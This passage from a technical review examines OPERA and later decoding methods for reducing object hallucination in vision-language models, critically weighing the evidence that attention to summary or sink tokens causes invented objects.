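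Huang and colleagues list short answers, weak vision and very strong learned associations as OPERA's limits, but do not mention that OPERA might make answers worse. Anyone who wants a model to both answer questions and describe pictures should therefore test OPERA on each task separately.

### Time and memory

OPERA needs much more time and memory than greedy decoding, although its paper calls it a "nearly free lunch". On LLaVA-1.5, Jiang and colleagues measured 34.62 seconds per description with OPERA and 3.36 with greedy decoding, about ten times as long. Generating 1,000 descriptions would therefore take almost ten hours instead of 56 minutes. Peak memory rose by a third, from 14.6 to 19.5 gigabytes, which is too much for a 16-gigabyte graphics card.

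*Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* similarly reports that OPERA takes 24.70 seconds against 3.44, about seven times as long, and uses 44% more memory. *CoFi-Dec* and *ONLY* (2025) give exactly the same figures for OPERA, so the three papers amount to one measurement.

Anand and colleagues also timed beam search, so the time it adds can be separated from the time OPERA adds. Their test on LLaVA-1.5 took 215 seconds with sampling, 531 with five-beam search and 1,947 with OPERA. CHAIR_S was 57.0%, 50.7% and 49.1%, respectively. Beam search alone achieved four-fifths of OPERA's improvement over sampling with less than a fifth of the additional time.

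## Later methods and the dispute over summary tokens

Several research groups have built new methods on OPERA's account of hallucination, but they disagree about how much of it is correct. The account combines three claims that need separate evidence: summary tokens predict where hallucinations occur, heavy attention to these tokens causes the hallucinations, and suppressing that attention reduces them. A full stop could predict errors without causing them, because a new sentence often introduces new objects. A method could also reduce errors for a reason other than the one its designers give.

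### The base-rate problem

Huang and colleagues rely on the observations that hallucinations often start within ten tokens of a summary token and that CHAIR scores are higher in passages that follow more of these tokens. They do not report how often correct statements start in the same places.

That base rate is probably high. Jiang and colleagues print three descriptions generated by LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary decoding. They describe a motorcycle show, a man with a sandwich and two women playing a video game. About 47% of the words come within ten tokens after a full stop, if each word and punctuation mark counts as one token. Errors placed at random would therefore fall within that range almost half the time.

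Shukla and Kira (2026), in *SAGE*, report that 88.4% of hallucination errors occur within five tokens after a "sink token", their term for a token that attracts a lot of attention but has little meaning. However, they identify these tokens from a fixed list rather than by measuring attention. The list contains the common punctuation marks and the words "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet". In the same three descriptions, 64% of all words come within five tokens after an item on this list.

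Even that comparison is imperfect, because only a word that names something can be an invented object. The three descriptions introduce 15 real or invented objects of the kinds that CHAIR counts, and 12 of them (80%) first appear within five tokens after a listed item. Phrases such as "In addition to the motorcycle, there are a few bottles" produce this pattern whether or not the bottles exist. Three descriptions are too few for a good estimate, and several of the objects fall exactly on the fifth token. But if the true base rate is near 80%, a figure of 88.4% is only weak evidence that errors cluster after sink tokens.

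CHAIR and the number of summary tokens both rise with the length of the text, which could explain the link between them. Jiang and colleagues divided the descriptions of 200 images into 20 stages and found that the average logit of real objects fell as the description went on, while that of invented objects rose. Huang and colleagues' explanation predicts this drift, but so does the simpler one that a model names the obvious objects first.

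To separate the two, a researcher could compare passages that start at the same position and follow the same number of named objects, but have different numbers of summary tokens before them. One way to get such passages is to have the model describe the same picture in short sentences and in long ones. A researcher could also compare full stops that attract a strong stripe with full stops at similar positions that do not. Huang and colleagues make neither comparison.

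### What the successors keep and change

The closest successor, *DOPRA* (Wei and Zhang, 2024), keeps OPERA's beam search, penalty and rollback but takes the attention weights from layer 12 instead of the last layer, layer 32. Wei and Zhang found that stripes are already clear in layers 12 to 20 and concluded that hallucination begins "early". However, a stripe in layer 12 also needs several later tokens to form, so using an earlier layer does not reveal hallucination earlier in the text, and DOPRA still needs the rollback. In the example on the paper's first page, the descriptions from OPERA and DOPRA differ only by the word "fully".

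TAME departs much further from OPERA. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening Anchor Token*, argue that a decoding method does not need to penalise summary tokens, which they call anchor tokens. They look instead for the cause of concentrated attention in the matrix that combines the model's query and key parameters. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the matrix stretches or flips token vectors in different directions. In their analysis, two sums over the eigenvalues w of a version of this matrix, weighted by how the token vectors vary, determine the pattern of attention:

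- Attention concentrates on a few tokens when Σw is far from zero and Σw² is close to zero.
- Attention spreads evenly when Σw is close to zero and Σw² is finite.

A thousand eigenvalues of 0.01 have a sum of 10 but a sum of squares of only 0.1, so attention is concentrated. If half of them were −0.01 instead, the sum would be zero and attention would spread out. Tang and colleagues consider some concentration useful, because a model with perfectly even attention would gradually lose the differences between its tokens. They attribute hallucination to too much concentration, which they link to a "polarized" spread of eigenvalues. TAME adjusts this spread while the model generates text, and they report that it reduces the share of invented objects without adding inference time.

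The derivation treats tokens as independent draws from a single normal distribution, but the words of a sentence are not. The empirical support is again a correlation between whole captions with hallucinations and higher "token propagation probabilities", a measure of how likely tokens are to pass information on. In Tang and colleagues' results, the strongest stripes in the deeper layers also fall mainly on the system prompt, the fixed text before the image, not on punctuation in the answer.

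KVSmooth, the method of Jiang and colleagues, removes OPERA's delay. OPERA looks down a column of the attention map, so it must wait for later tokens. KVSmooth looks along the new token's own row and calculates its entropy, averaged over the heads:

z = −Σ α_j log α_j

Here α_j is the attention weight that the new token gives to token j. Even attention over four tokens gives an entropy of 1.39, while 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others gives 0.17. Jiang and colleagues argue that a token with high entropy averages over everything before it, ends up similar to most later tokens and therefore attracts their attention.

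The method then changes what the model has stored for that token. Besides a key, each token has a value, the vector of information that it passes on to tokens that attend to it. KVSmooth blends both with those of the previous token:

K̂_t = (1 − λ)K_t + λK̂_{t−1}

V̂_t = (1 − λ)V_t + λV̂_{t−1}

The strength λ depends on how the token's entropy ranks among the latest 15. If 12 of them have lower entropy, λ is 12/15 = 0.8, and the token keeps a fifth of its own key and value. The method needs no beam search or rollback. On LLaVA-1.5, generating a description took 3.61 seconds, only slightly longer than with greedy decoding.

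SAGE treats sink tokens as moments for a check and does not try to suppress them. Whenever the model writes a token on the list, the method does the following:

1. It extracts the nouns and adjectives written since the last check.
2. It maps where in the image the sink token attends, using the model's middle layers.
3. It uses Grad-CAM, a technique based on gradients, to map which parts of the image most affected the scores of the extracted words.
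4. It measures the overlap of the two maps. Above 0.5, it sharpens the attention on the same regions. Below 0.5, it spreads the attention more widely.

In SAGE's formulas for the last step, a factor above 1 sharpens attention and one below 1 spreads it, but the settings in the appendix are the other way round. Anyone reimplementing SAGE would need to check which direction is correct.

EAH, short for "enhancing attention heads", is based on a more favourable view of concentrated attention. It adjusts the attention heads in the early layers, where concentrating attention on image tokens appears to help the model. Shukla and Kira include it in their comparison.

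### How much the newer methods gain

The table shows CHAIR_S in percent on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. Only scores from the same group are comparable.

| Tested by | Method | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Greedy decoding | 41.8 |
| | OPERA | 44.2 |
| | KVSmooth, same strength for every token | 36.2 |
| | KVSmooth | 18.2 |
| Shukla and Kira | OPERA | 45.2 |
| | EAH | 37.8 |
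| | SAGE, with a check every ten tokens | 39.4 |
| | SAGE | 21.3 |

KVSmooth and SAGE both score less than half as high as OPERA, but not because their descriptions are shorter or say less. F1 rose from 77.5 to 79.2 with KVSmooth. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, SAGE's descriptions covered 57.2% of the labelled objects, compared with 45.3% for OPERA's.

SAGE's score may make it look somewhat better than it is. The score averages runs with limits of 256 and 512 tokens, but in their comparison of settings, Shukla and Kira report 29.7% for the same model and settings with the 512-token limit. To produce the average, the 256-token run would need a score of about 13%. But the lower limit should hardly affect the score, because Jiang and colleagues' timings imply that LLaVA-1.5's descriptions average only about 108 tokens. The average and the 29.7% figure may come from different sets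 of images.

A method can also achieve a large gain without targeting summary tokens. In Jiang and colleagues' test, MiddleLayer, which adjusts the middle layers' attention to the image, reached a CHAIR_S of 17.8% on LLaVA-1.5, slightly better than KVSmooth, but with a somewhat lower F1 (75.9). It failed on InstructBLIP, where CHAIR_S rose from 61.4% to 75.0%.

### Do summary tokens cause hallucination?

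The best evidence for a causal role comes from the two comparisons in the table in which researchers kept the method the same and changed only where, or how strongly, it acted. KVSmooth worked much better when it smoothed high-entropy tokens more strongly than others, with no loss of F1. SAGE worked much better when it intervened at sink tokens rather than at regular intervals.

Neither comparison isolates attention to summary tokens, though. On LLaVA-1.5, KVSmooth's limits keep λ between 0.7 and about 0.93, so even the token with the lowest entropy takes 70% of its key and value from its predecessor. KVSmooth therefore smooths the entire text heavily, and suspected summary tokens somewhat more. Jiang and colleagues also chose the constant smoothing strength that gave the highest F1, not the lowest CHAIR, so stronger constant smoothing might have closed part of the gap.

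Another of their experiments suggests that what a token passes on matters more than how much attention it attracts. Smoothing only the keys, which determine attention, brought LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate to 35.6%, while smoothing the values as well brought it to 18.2%. On InstructBLIP, smoothing only the keys made hallucination worse (73.2%, against 61.4% with greedy decoding), while smoothing both reduced it to 42.2%. These results fit the idea that information degrades as it passes through the text better than they fit the premise of OPERA's penalty, that excessive attention is itself the problem.

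A simpler weakness in SAGE's comparison is that SAGE probably intervenes more often than the version that acts every ten tokens, since the three LLaVA-1.5 descriptions contain a token from the list about once every seven. A fixed interval can also split a phrase such as "wooden dining table", which makes the check less reliable. Because Shukla and Kira select the tokens from a list, their result would be the same if punctuation marked useful boundaries but attracted no unusual attention.

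Jiang and colleagues describe the link between entropy and hallucination as causal, but their direct evidence for it is a "weak positive correlation". When tokens had higher entropy, invented objects tended to have higher scores and real objects lower ones. Position in the text could explain both trends, because Jiang and colleagues had already shown that the scores of invented objects rise and those of real objects fall as a description goes on. Anything else that increases over the description would show the same correlations.

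Their evidence that high-entropy tokens are summary tokens is also uncertain. It is an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between entropy and the attention each token later receives. Two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated, unless the researchers first subtract the averages. For example, (1, 2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a correlation of zero.

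Sceptics argue that punctuation marks the places where a model moves on to something new, and that errors are more likely there with or without a stripe. This would explain why errors follow full stops, why they increase with length and why a full stop is a good moment for a check. It does not explain why KVSmooth's smoothing of the stored keys and values helps so much, though smoothing may make the model less likely to change the subject. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that sink tokens appear at "major semantic transitions".

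### Evidence from sinks in the prompt

There are more direct experiments on attention, but they concern tokens in the prompt. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, studied why models answer "yes" too often. In the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5, they moved all attention from the system tokens (everything before the image) to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already had. For example, a split of 70% system, 20% image and 10% question would become 67% image and 33% question.

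On three of Chan and colleagues' six tests, the unmodified model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although only about half the correct answers were "yes". Shifting attention from system tokens to other tokens reduced this bias on all six tests and improved accuracy on five. Removing the attention to system tokens without shifting it elsewhere made little difference. The gains were usually largest when all the removed attention went to the question rather than the image.

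This shows that changing attention can change errors, which the correlations do not show. But it counts against the view that neglect of the image is the whole problem. Chan and colleagues found that their changes had much weaker effects on other kinds of output than on yes-or-no answers, so the result provides little evidence about long descriptions, where OPERA is meant to help.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten newer models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. In most of them, a few image tokens attract a large share of the attention whatever the question is. They found that the keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the "text sink", the text token in the prompt that receives the most attention. They then removed the component in that direction from the image tokens' keys and left the values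 unchanged.

In the four models with strong image sinks and full attention in every layer, the attention freed from the image sinks went to the text sink rather than the relevant object, and accuracy changed by at most three points. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image instead, attention to the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve, apparently because the image sinks had contributed little to the attention output. They held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output, because their values are small.

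OPERA measures attention weights and ignores value vectors. If full stops behave like these image sinks, a stripe shows where the model puts surplus attention, and penalising it would not restore the image's influence on the output. This cannot be assumed, because the image tokens that act as sinks in Gemma-4 do carry information, and removing them changed the model's output. They act as sinks because most of the model's layers can attend only to nearby tokens, which often puts the text sink out of reach.

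Two papers from November 2026 by Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues also study a sink at the start of the prompt. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, copying the sink's key to another token made that token attract far more attention, whereas copying the sink's value had almost no such effect. A decoding method based on this finding changed POPE accuracy by −0.1 to +1.9 points on four models. *BOS Summary* let the first token gather information from the whole prompt, making it a summary token by design. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, this changed POPE accuracy by −0.4 to +1.2 points. A token that attracts heavy attention and carries a summary therefore does not necessarily make hallucination worse, at least in answers to questions about objects.

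A researcher could adapt Zhang and colleagues' technique to test OPERA's explanation by taking a half-finished description, choosing a full stop with a strong stripe, and editing its key so that it attracts less attention, while leaving its value and the text unchanged. If over-trust causes hallucination, the edit should make invented objects less probable in the next sentence without doing the same to real ones. The same edit to a full stop without a stripe should have much less effect. If the attention moves to the sink in the prompt and the next sentence stays the same, the stripe is a by-product.
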